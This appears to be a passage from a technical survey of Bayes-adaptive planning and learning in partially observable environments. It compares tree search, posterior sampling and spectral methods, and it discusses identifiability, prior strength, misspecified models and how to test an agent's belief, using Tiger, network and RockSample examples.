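Lookahead failed on the six-computer network. The only run that finished in a reasonable time used a depth of one and 50 particles. Even this search requires up to 39 belief updates, each producing 50 × 64 new augmented states, or about 7 billion counts in total if every state has its own tables. A depth of one is also too shallow for the problem. Rebooting a failed computer lowers the reward by 20 immediately and raises it by 10 in each later step, so it is worthwhile only if the planner looks at least three steps ahead. A search that deep has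 up to 59,319 beliefs at the bottom of the tree.

Plain BA-POMCP ran 4,096 simulations within five seconds and reached an average return of about −198. The version with all three speedups matched that return in under two seconds and reached about −190 in under three. For comparison, if all six computers start out working and fail independently with probability 0.05 per step, doing nothing for 20 steps returns roughly −230.

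Katt and colleagues gave the agent an accurate prior here, so the result shows that the search can plan with 55,744 counts, but not that the agent can learn them. They had tried a noisy prior but found the results uninformative, because a better planner then gets closer to the best policy for the wrong belief. They tested learning on the smaller three-computer network, where they randomly changed each transition probability in the prior by 0.15. All the variants improved with experience there, using only 100 simulations per action.

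### Posterior sampling with hidden states

With posterior sampling, the agent only has to solve an ordinary POMDP occasionally, instead of searching over augmented states. Theorists judge the method by its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy for the true model. Bayesian regret is the average of this shortfall over the prior.

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, gave the first such algorithm for POMDPs with regret that grows more slowly than time. It assumes that the agent knows the observation probabilities and must learn only the transitions, so it does not apply to the Tiger problem with an unknown sensor. For each model, the agent keeps a probability and a separate belief about the state. At the start of each episode, it draws a model, computes that model's optimal policy, and follows it using that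 model's state belief.

If the list of models is finite, each episode is twice as long as the last, and the regret bound grows with the logarithm of time. The proof requires any two models' predictions of the next observation to differ by at least some minimum amount, whatever the agent has done so far. With a continuous range of models, the bound grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps, under two further technical assumptions. Because the agent cannot count its visits to hidden states, the algorithm in this case uses expected counts, rounded up and never allowed to fall.

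Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, regard that algorithm as computationally impractical and the assumptions for the general case as impossible to verify. Their version learns both the transition and the observation probabilities. It draws a model at the start of each episode of H steps, follows the policy that is optimal for that model, and updates the belief when the episode ends. The Bayesian regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, and in general exponentially with H. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, where any algorithm's regret is at least proportional to √(|A|^(H−1) × K) and |A| is the number of actions. With three actions and 20 steps, √(|A|^(H−1)) is about 34,000.

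The exponential factor disappears if the observations always reveal enough about the state. Tang and colleagues require at least as many possible observations as states, and they require the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities to stay above some α > 0. Their bound grows as 1/α². For a sensor that hears the tiger on the correct side with probability p, the smallest singular value is 2p − 1. Lowering the accuracy from 85% to 65% therefore reduces α from 0.7 to 0.3 and makes the bound more than five times as large.

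This condition must hold at every step, whatever the agent does. It fails in problems where the agent must choose to gather information, because a Tiger agent that does not listen, or an administrator who does not ping, learns nothing about the current state. The network problem also has only three observations for its 64 states. The polynomial guarantee for posterior sampling therefore does not cover the problems where deliberate tests matter most.

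Tang and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the observation and the action, so the agent always sees its reward. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues let an unobserved cost depend on the hidden state. In that case, A and B in the test example could produce identical observations under both models, and posterior sampling would never identify the true model. The requirement that any two models predict different observations rules out such cases.

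Stronger results exist only for problems with visible states. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that plain posterior sampling has the best possible worst-case growth rate of regret, up to logarithmic factors, under any prior. Such guarantees concern long runs. Their bound for a problem with 36 visible states, seven actions and 20 steps per episode, leaving out constants and logarithms, is larger than the most the agent could lose until about 214,000 episodes.

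*Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) also assumes visible states, but allows actions that reveal nothing about the model. In one of its examples, a manager who closes a server can't see how many customers would have arrived. Posterior sampling still learns the arrival rate, because opening an empty server is the best action under every candidate rate. In general, the agent must keep visiting some state where the best action is informative whichever model is true. A separate test that costs money and earns nothing can't meet that condition.

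Information-directed sampling is designed for these cases. It scores each option by the square of its expected shortfall divided by the information it is expected to give about which action is best, and chooses a mix of actions with the lowest score. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) reports that it can perform far better than posterior sampling, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that the regret bounds proved for posterior sampling in simple one-step problems also apply to it. However, the score ignores how many decisions remain. Suppose the test costs 2, the agent never sees the payoffs of A and B, and it has only one decision to make. The method tests first because A gives no information, although testing first is worth 7.2 and A is worth 8. With two or more decisions, testing first is correct.

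### Average models with a bonus for uncertainty

A designer can encourage a planner that uses the average model to explore by adding a bonus to the reward wherever the belief is uncertain. The planner then solves a single model with altered rewards, which takes far less computation than planning over beliefs. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out that a simple bonus can mislead the agent when the estimated reward is unreliable. They weight the estimated reward by 1 − w and the uncertainty by w, where w is the current uncertainty divided by its maximum. If uncertainty is 1/√n after n visits, w is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. They prove that the regret is nearly the best possible, but only when states are visible. When states are hidden, the agent can only estimate n.

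In the test example, a bonus proportional to the expected information could make the average-model planner buy the test. The test resolves 0.47 bits of uncertainty at p = 0.9, so a bonus of more than about 2.1 per bit outweighs the cost of 1. But the same bonus would make the planner pay 1 to learn which of two equally likely factories built the machine, even if the answer affects no payoff, because it resolves a full bit. A Bayes-optimal agent pays only for information that could change its actions.

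### One fitted model and four sources of error

In October 2026, Tan and Xu combined particle filtering, a single model refitted as data arrive, and tree search in one algorithm, PF-MCTQ. The agent plans d steps ahead in a tree, then estimates the remaining value with QMDP, a shortcut that assumes the state will be visible from the next step on. It also occasionally takes a random action to gather data about every action.

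Their bound on the total regret separates four sources of error. They measured each on a version of Tiger in which the position is partly random at every step and the discount factor is 0.8:

| Source of error | What reduces it | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model | more steps T | total grows as T^0.57 (the bound allows T^0.75) |
| Tracking the state with particles | more particles | 0.144 with 8, 0.012 with 512 |
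| Sampling in the search | more simulations per action | 0.171 with 4, 0.015 with 512 |
| Assuming that the state becomes visible | a deeper tree | 0.314 at depth 0, 0.022 at depth 12 |

The agent needed 64 particles, 64 simulations per action and a depth of nine to bring each of the last three errors below 0.05. Each of these errors adds a fixed loss at every step, so without a larger computing budget the total loss from them grows in proportion to time, however much data the agent collects.

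QMDP assigns no value to gathering information. In the Tiger problem with a free waiting action, it assumes that the agent will know the tiger's position after its next action, whether it listens or waits, so it always values waiting 1 higher than listening. A deeper tree postpones this assumption, but Tan and Xu acknowledge that in some problems shallow planning never gathers the information the agent needs. The algorithm also keeps only one model, so it assigns no value to finding out which model is true.

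The regret bound depends on conditions that make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Every action must have some chance of reaching the same set of states, and every observation must be possible in every state. The proof covers tree searches that pick actions without regard to earlier results, such as by uniform random choice, but not searches that use BA-POMCP's score.

Most of Tan and Xu's larger experiments used a depth of 0, which is pure QMDP. One of these used HeartSteps, a benchmark in which the agent can give up some reward to measure a hidden state. They ran PF-MCTQ without measuring. It usually beat the simple baseline but did worse than a non-measuring method tailored to the benchmark.

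### When full planning pays for itself

The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest possible Bayesian regret by definition. The regret of posterior sampling is therefore an upper bound on how much full planning could improve on it. If that regret is small compared with the returns at stake, a designer can use posterior sampling instead of full planning.

The test example shows what determines the size of the gain. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B many times with the same unknown model, and can buy the test once at the start. In the "seen" columns, it sees each payoff, so choosing A once also reveals the model. In the "unseen" columns, it never sees them. The table gives the expected total:

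| Method | 1 choice | 10 choices, seen | 100 choices, seen | 10 choices, unseen | 100 choices, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal (tests first) | 8.2 | 91 | 919 | 91 | 919 |
| Average model | 8 | 90.8 | 918.8 | 80 | 800 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw each time | 7.4 | 90 | 918 | 74 | 740 |

If the agent sees its payoffs, full planning gains at most 1 in total over posterior sampling, however long the run, because the agent learns the model from its payoffs even with the simpler methods. If it doesn't see them, it loses 1.2 per choice with the average model and 1.8 with posterior sampling, and these losses continue for the whole run. Unseen payoffs are common when states are hidden. A doctor may never find out whether an untreated patient recovered, and an administrator who doesn't ping a computer may not know that it has failed.

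Full planning also matters when early mistakes are harmful or irreversible, because a low average regret over 100,000 episodes doesn't help an agent that will have only ten. The tree search takes a few seconds per action for problems of the sizes in the 2017 experiments. It is harder to justify when the agent must react in milliseconds, or when the prior is so rough that the computed value of a test depends mostly on arbitrary counts. In the example, raising the prior on model 1 from 0.90 to 0.92 makes the test no longer worthwhile.

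If the environment offers only a few dedicated tests, an agent can often get most of the benefit without a full search. It plans with one of the methods that need less computation, and before each decision it compares the value of acting now with the value of testing first and then acting on the updated belief. This one-step lookahead, restricted to the tests, finds the value of 8.2 in the example. It misses cases where no single test is worthwhile but a series is, as with the Tiger agent that can wait without penalty.

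Another option is to do much of the computation in advance. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks on many environments drawn from a generator to approximate the belief and the Bayes-optimal policy together, then improves each decision with a particle-based search. With larger planning budgets, training on a single graphics processor was more efficient in both data and running time than in earlier methods. The experiments covered optimising an unknown function and a grid world with uncertain rewards, both with visible states. With hidden states, the networks would also have to learn to track the agent's state under dynamics that differ between training environments.

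## Testing whether the belief finds the true dynamics

The planners described so far take the belief as given, so even a thorough search leads to bad actions if the belief settles on the wrong dynamics. More data does not always prevent this. In one version of the Tiger problem, the agent can listen a million times and still have no idea where the tiger is.

### Readings without a meaning

Suppose the designer knows nothing about the sensor and sets the prior counts to (1, 1, 1, 1) instead of (5, 3, 3, 5). The agent hears "left". This reading had probability 0.5 whichever side the tiger was on, so the belief stays at 0.5. The counts are now (2, 1, 1, 1) if the tiger is on the left and (1, 1, 2, 1) if it is on the right. A second "left" has probability 2/3 in either case, so the belief remains at 0.5. Listening never changes the belief because the two cases remain symmetric.

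Over many episodes, the agent learns that two readings in the same episode agree 74.5% of the time, which is 0.85² + 0.15². The sensor must therefore be right either 85% or 15% of the time. A 15% sensor is the true sensor with the names of the two states exchanged, and it gives each sequence of readings the same probability as the true sensor does.

Dynamics are identifiable if the observable data can in principle distinguish them from every other candidate. Most identifiability theorems treat models that differ only in the names of their hidden states as the same. Ross and colleagues point out that when several models explain the data equally well, the posterior usually has a peak at each of them, and any of them is good enough for predicting observations. That isn't enough for the Tiger agent, because the reward for opening the left-hand door depends on which of the two states is "tiger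 on the left".

The prior (5, 3, 3, 5) breaks the tie because its density at the true sensor is (0.85 ÷ 0.15)⁴, or about 1,030, times its density at the mirror image. Since both sensors predict the same readings, listening never changes that ratio, and in the long run the agent is 99.9% sure that hearing "left" means the tiger is on the left. With (3, 5, 5, 3), it would be just as sure of the opposite and would nearly always open the tiger's door.

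A weak hint may not be enough. With counts of (1.5, 1, 1, 1.5), the ratio is only 5.7, so the agent's belief about the tiger's side settles at no more than 0.85. Opening a door is then worth −6.5, so the agent keeps listening forever.

The designer can also use other evidence to match the learned states to their real names. If the agent counts its rewards as observations, a single penalty of 100 is enough. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, suggest using known signatures, such as a sensor pattern that mostly occurs in one state. The signatures can be approximate, as long as they differ enough from each other.

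### Different dynamics, identical observations

Exchanged names are a mild ambiguity, because the two models describe the same world. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct two models that describe different worlds and still agree on every observation. Each has three states in a row. The action "sense" shows whether the system is at the left end, "reset" shows the same and then moves it there, and "float" moves it at random and shows nothing. The middle and right-hand states therefore always look alike. With the states of the two models matched as closely as possible, "float" has these probabilities of leading to the left, middle and right-hand states:

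| From | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
| middle | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| right | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

An agent that starts at the left end and floats twice is back there with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 in model 1. In model 2 the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475, which is also 0.41. Shaw and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every sequence of actions, so a Bayesian agent that considers both will always keep its prior odds between them.

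The agent's own behaviour can cause the same problem even when the world is identifiable. If a Tiger agent opens a door after a single reading in every episode, it hears "left" half the time whether its sensor is 85% or 55% accurate. To tell these cases apart, it needs at least two readings in the same episode, because how often they agree depends on the sensor's accuracy. An agent that trusts its sensor too much may therefore never collect the evidence that would correct this.

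### When the data are enough

Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a model that explains the data well must also be close to the truth, apart from the names of its states. In the basic version, there are four:

- The observations separate the hidden states, so that two different beliefs about the state always predict different observations. This requires at least as many observations as states.
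- No action wipes out the information about the previous state.
- The agent chooses each action with at least some minimum probability after every observation.
- The agent's behaviour keeps taking it through all the states, and the effect of its starting point fades quickly.

They then take any candidate model and compare the logarithm of the probability it gives the data with the same quantity for the true model. Call the shortfall G. With probability at least 1 − δ, after enough steps n, the total error in the candidate's observation probabilities is at most

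C × √(H ÷ n), where H = G + 2d ln(2|Ω|n) + 2 ln(4/δ) + 2

and the same holds for the transition probabilities of each action with a different constant C. Here d is the number of free parameters. One of their examples is a warehouse robot with three hidden conditions (healthy, degraded or critical), three actions and four kinds of sensor reading, which gives d = 29. For a candidate that fits as well as the truth and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.26 after 10,000 steps and 0.03 after a million. The constant C can be large, because it grows as the sensor gets less informative or as some action or state gets rarer. The formula is therefore more useful for the rate than for the size of the error.

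The theorem does not depend on how the agent found the candidate, so it also covers a model drawn from a Bayesian belief. The true model's score is unknown, but the true model can't fit the data better than the best-fitting model, so the candidate's shortfall from the best fit is an upper bound on G. The result also holds within a restricted family, such as one with tied parameters, if the family contains the true model.

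However, the proof assumes that the agent picks each action from its latest observation alone. A planner that acts on its belief uses the whole history and stops trying actions that look unprofitable. The guarantee therefore fits a separate exploration phase better than a Bayes-optimal agent. Tiger also breaks the second condition, because opening a door erases all information about where the tiger was. Zhang and colleagues relax this condition so that it applies to the actions collectively.

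When there are more states than observations, a single observation can't separate the states, but a sequence of observations may. Zhang and colleagues require that some fixed sequence of m − 1 actions yields m observations, counting the one before the first action, that together separate every belief. This means |Ω|^m must be at least |S|, so with three observations and 64 states, m must be at least 4. The agent has to carry out such action sequences regularly, and every pair of states must still differ at least slightly in their probabilities for a single observation.

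Even under these conditions, the number of observations needed to learn the dynamics grows exponentially with the number of states in some problems. In those problems, past observations carry almost no information about some differences between states. Zhang and colleagues add a condition that rules out such problems, and the required data then grow only polynomially. Their theorem assumes that observation probabilities depend on the state alone, so it does not directly cover a sensor that the agent has to point at something, such as a ping in the network problem.

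### Spectral methods and their regret

Spectral methods recover the dynamics without using the likelihood. They count how often short sequences of observations occur together, arrange the frequencies in a matrix, and factorise it. The method of Shaw and colleagues also estimates the number of hidden states, which a Bayes-adaptive POMDP has to assume. It recovers the Tiger problem completely. When some states look alike under every useful action, it recovers only the movements between groups of such states, and their two-model example shows that no method can do better from observations alone. The recovery guarantee assumes unlimited data.

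These methods keep a single estimate and no prior, but their regret shows how fast data alone can lead to good decisions. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) learns both the transition and observation probabilities, and its regret grows as T^(2/3) over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It leaves open whether √T is possible. A rough calculation explains the 2/3 exponent. If the agent only explores for n steps, it loses an amount proportional to n, and its estimates are then off by about 1/√n. Each remaining step loses about that much, so the total loss is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3).

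Learning while acting well avoids this trade-off. In *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025) give an algorithm whose regret against the optimal policy grows as √(T log T). They assume that the agent knows its observation probabilities, that there are at least as many observations as states, and that every action can lead from any state to any other. Tiger fails the last assumption, because listening never moves the tiger. They also assume an exact planner for each estimated POMDP. Their *Spectral Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward POMDPs* (2025) does not require known observation probabilities, and according to Zhang and colleagues the regret still grows as √T, up to logarithms. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants.

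If the agent needs several steps to tell states apart, it cannot in general achieve the faster rate. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that regret must then grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), unless it grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The action sequences that reveal the state may earn poor rewards, so the agent may have to give up reward to get information, as it did with the deliberate tests.

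### Good decisions without the true dynamics

If an agent's rewards depend only on what it observes, it loses nothing by confusing the two models of Shaw and colleagues, because every policy earns the same under both. Accordingly, in their experiments on Tiger, a small maze and the three-state problem, the same planner earned about equal returns with the true model, a learned POMDP and a purely predictive model. Expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit hidden-state models, consistently settled on models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong internal probabilities.

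The true dynamics matter when the goal is defined by the hidden state. In one test, Shaw and colleagues wanted the agent to reach and stay in the middle of a noisy hallway, where its observations are ambiguous. A planner rewarded for the ambiguous observations couldn't distinguish being in the middle from being unsure of its position, and made unnecessary resets. A planner rewarded for the middle state itself behaved correctly once the learned transitions became accurate. The same applies to a doctor who cares whether the patient is ill, not only what the tests show.

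An agent can also plan without modeling hidden states. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, treat a window of the last few actions and observations as a visible state, learn how one window leads to the next, and plan with ordinary methods for visible states. They bound how much data from a single run this requires. The drawback is the number of windows, which is (|A| × |Ω|)^w for a window of w steps, or 59,319 for three steps in the six-computer network. A short window also drops old observations that are still informative. While the Tiger agent listens, its oldest reading is exactly as informative as its newest.

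Zhang and colleagues list it as an open question whether near-optimal decisions over an unlimited horizon require accurate dynamics at all.

### How strong a prior to use

If the data can identify the dynamics, the size of the prior counts determines how long that takes. Suppose a lamp shows the Tiger agent where the tiger is for 40 readings, and 34 of them are correct. The prior mean is 62.5% in every row below, but the designer holds it with 8, 80 or 800 counts. The agent then plans as if its estimate were exact, with a discount factor of 0.95:

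| Prior counts (correct, wrong) | Estimated accuracy | Lead before opening a door | Return with the true 85% sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 81% | 3 readings | 16.3 |
| (50, 30) | 70% | 4 readings | 8.6 |
| (500, 300) | 64% | 6 readings | −1.2 |

An agent that knew the sensor's accuracy would earn 19.4, and one that ignored the 40 readings and trusted the prior mean would earn −4.3. The agent with the weak prior recovers most of this difference, and the one with the strong prior recovers almost none. If the sensor stays 85% accurate, the estimated accuracy reaches 80% after 28 readings with a prior of 8 counts, 280 with 80 and 2,800 with 800. A designer should therefore set the total count to the number of real readings the prior information is worth.

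Ross and colleagues tested several priors on 3 × 3 RockSample in 2011. In one set of runs, they drew each sensor accuracy in the prior from a range centred on the true value, up to 0.25 either side. The width of the range hardly mattered, and the average return was above 6.3 after 30 episodes in every case, because a prior centred on the true values is already very informative.

In another set, the robot started with one wrong reading and k correct ones at every distance, for k = 2, 4, 8 and 16. All four priors led to near-optimal returns, but larger values of k took longer, up to about 80 episodes for the overconfident (1, 16) prior described earlier.

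Seventeen counts can cause such a delay. If the true accuracy at some distance were 70%, the estimate would need 65 readings at that distance to fall from 94% to 75%. The robot's confidence in its sensor probably also slowed learning, since it could sample a rock after one "good" reading, and a single reading of a rock that is equally likely to be good or bad gives no information about accuracy.

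Ross and colleagues also made the true sensor worse by adding a constant chance of error at all distances. Returns fell and learning slowed because a noisier sensor lowers the best possible return and makes it harder for the robot to work out which readings were wrong.

### When the true model is not in the family

A prior can also give the true model zero probability, as in the earlier example of an 85% sensor whose only candidate accuracies were 80% and 70%. Bayesian updating then converges on the candidate that predicts the data best on average. This is the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(o) ln(p(o) ÷ q(o)), where p is the true probability of each outcome and q the model's. The divergence is the average evidence each observation provides against the model.

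*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) demonstrates this with a coin and two candidate values for the probability of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the coin is fair and the candidates start out equally likely. The agent first predicts 0.45, an error of 0.05. The divergence is 0.020 for the candidate 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, so after 100 tosses the odds are typically about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6. The agent then predicts about 0.6, so the data have increased its error to about 0.10.

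In a decision problem, the closest model also depends on what the agent does. In the earlier example, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each reading. An agent that assumes the tiger stays still estimates the accuracy of its 85% accurate sensor as 81% from successive readings and as 70% from readings five steps apart. The belief therefore converges to a different accuracy if the planner starts to listen longer. The new estimate can change the plan again, so an agent with the wrong model family may never reach a stable answer.

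Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections assume that the true model is in the family. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best on average over the prior, which guarantees nothing about an environment the prior rules out. The likelihood theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires the true model to be among the candidates. Goo and Hong allow any prior for posterior sampling, but their regret is an average over that prior, so the true model must still be drawn from it. Even when the true model is in the family, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that a method can do well on average and still learn badly on individual problems. For example, a type of environment with a prior probability of 1% and a regret of 1,000 adds only 10 to the average regret.

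Some weaker results hold even when the model family or the prior is wrong. For visible states and recorded data, *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its regret bounds to a wrong family by measuring the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) bounds the prediction error of a Bayesian agent with a wrong prior by two terms, only one of which can be reduced with more data.

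A prior that has the right models with the wrong probabilities is less dangerous. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies the general problem in environments whose states may be hidden. For an exact planner, the definition of expected return gives a simple bound. If the probability of every event differs by at most ε between the assumed and true priors, and returns lie in a range of width B, then planning with the assumed prior loses at most 2εB on average. In the choice between A and B, an agent that assumes 90% for model 1 when the true frequency is 50% has ε = 0.4 and B = 20, so the bound is 16. The actual loss is 2, because the agent picks A, worth 0, when B is worth 2. The bound is not useful when the true model has no prior probability, because ε is then 1.

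### What a richer prior costs

If the prior may omit the true dynamics, it is usually right to add more models to it, because data can only shift belief among the models that the prior contains. A designer who suspects that the tiger moves can add the probability of moving as another unknown, and one who doubts a network of features can include several networks. A language model can also propose whole programs, as in the work of Six and colleagues.

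However, each addition requires more data. In the bound of Zhang and colleagues, H grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters d, so an agent with four times as many parameters needs roughly four times as many steps for the same guarantee. A richer family can also introduce new ambiguities. If both the tiger's movement and the sensor's accuracy are unknown, an agent that takes two readings per episode can't distinguish an 85% sensor and a moving tiger from an 81% sensor and a still one, because both predict that the readings agree about 70% of the time.

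A third reading can distinguish the two explanations, because the first and third readings agree 66% of the time if the tiger moves and still 70% of the time under the other explanation. The agent needs roughly 600 three-reading episodes before that gap is twice its standard error. Until then, the agent's choice between the explanations depends on its prior, and it is less certain about its sensor than it was with the smaller family of models.

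No prior covers everything. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* notes that even Gaussian processes, which are very flexible, cannot represent some functions exactly, such as a step function. A designer therefore has to test what happens when the prior does not cover the true dynamics.

### A test procedure

The tests begin in simulation, where the designer knows the true model and the true state. Some test environments should be drawn from the prior. In these environments, an exact belief is calibrated by construction, so events the agent gives an 80% probability should happen 80% of the time. If they don't, the problem is in the belief tracker, not the prior. Other environments should be fixed choices that the designer considers realistic.

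Ross and colleagues plot the agent's return over 100 episodes between two reference lines, one for a planner that knows the true model and one for a planner that uses the prior and never learns. Without these lines, a reader couldn't tell whether a low return came from slow learning or a hard problem. In the table of prior strengths, the agents had closed 87%, 55% and 13% of the gap between −4.3 and 19.4.

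Ross and colleagues measure error in the state belief by adding up the absolute differences between the agent's probabilities for the hidden states and those of an agent that knows the true model. This isolates the error caused by wrong dynamics. They caution that it covers only the situations the agent visits, so the model may still be wrong elsewhere. Chattopadhayay and Halder instead score the belief against the true state. They use the Brier score, which sums the squared errors, and the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. These scores also include uncertainty that no agent could avoid. For example, with two hidden states, a belief of 0.85 that is right 85% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.255, while a belief that stays at 0.5 scores 0.5.

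A belief that never changes can be a sign of a faulty update. When Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the observation step in their Tiger agent, its belief stayed at 0.5, and 23 of 25 episodes ran out of time while it was still listening. An agent with flat counts would behave the same way even though its update is correct.

Ross and colleagues measure the error in the dynamics by adding up the absolute errors in all the expected probabilities for each augmented state, then averaging over the belief. For Tiger with the prior (5, 3, 3, 5), the error starts at 4 × 0.225 = 0.9. The mirror-image sensor scores 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, although it predicts every reading as well as the true one. The designer should calculate the error twice, once with the state names as they are and once with the names that fit best. A large difference between the two means that the agent has learned the right dynamics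 but attached them to the wrong states.

The designer can test the agent's predictions by recording new episodes, summing the log probabilities that the agent gave to each observation, and comparing the total with the true model's. The episodes should include action sequences that the agent would not choose. The still-tiger model fits episodes with two readings perfectly and fails only on longer ones.

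To test the effect of a deliberately wrong prior, the runs should include a confident prior with the wrong mean, a mirrored prior, and an environment outside the family. These tests can change how methods rank. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) compared several algorithms on problems with visible states, and the best and worst methods under a reasonable prior swapped places under a misleading one. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a run with a wrong initial belief for their system but did not carry it out.

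Every method should use the same random seeds, so that the starting states and noise are the same for each. Chattopadhayay and Halder did this, but 40 episodes per method were still too few to distinguish three agents by return on a 64-state task. Ross and colleagues used at least 100 runs of 100 episodes for each problem.

Together, the measures help locate a fault:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
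|---|---|---|
| Good predictions, but a state belief that is stuck or reversed | exchanged names | count rewards as observations, or use a prior that favours one meaning |
| Poor predictions that improve slowly | an overconfident prior | divide the prior counts by ten |
| Poor predictions that improve with more particles | particle collapse | more particles, or refreshing them from the history |
| Poor predictions whatever the data and particles | the true model is outside the family | add the missing structure |
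| Accurate belief and dynamics, low return | the planner | more simulations or a deeper search |
| Wrong dynamics, return close to the planner that knows the truth | errors that affect no decision | nothing, unless the goal changes |

For the fifth case, Tan and Xu's regret bound is a useful guide because it separates planning errors from errors in the model and the belief.

On a real system, the true state and dynamics are unavailable, so the designer can test the belief only by its predictions and the return. These may not reveal in time that the belief has swapped the names of hidden states, because the predictions are the same under both namings and the return may arrive late or not at all. The designer therefore needs to learn the true state occasionally, for example through a biopsy or by having an engineer inspect a computer that the agent believes has failed.
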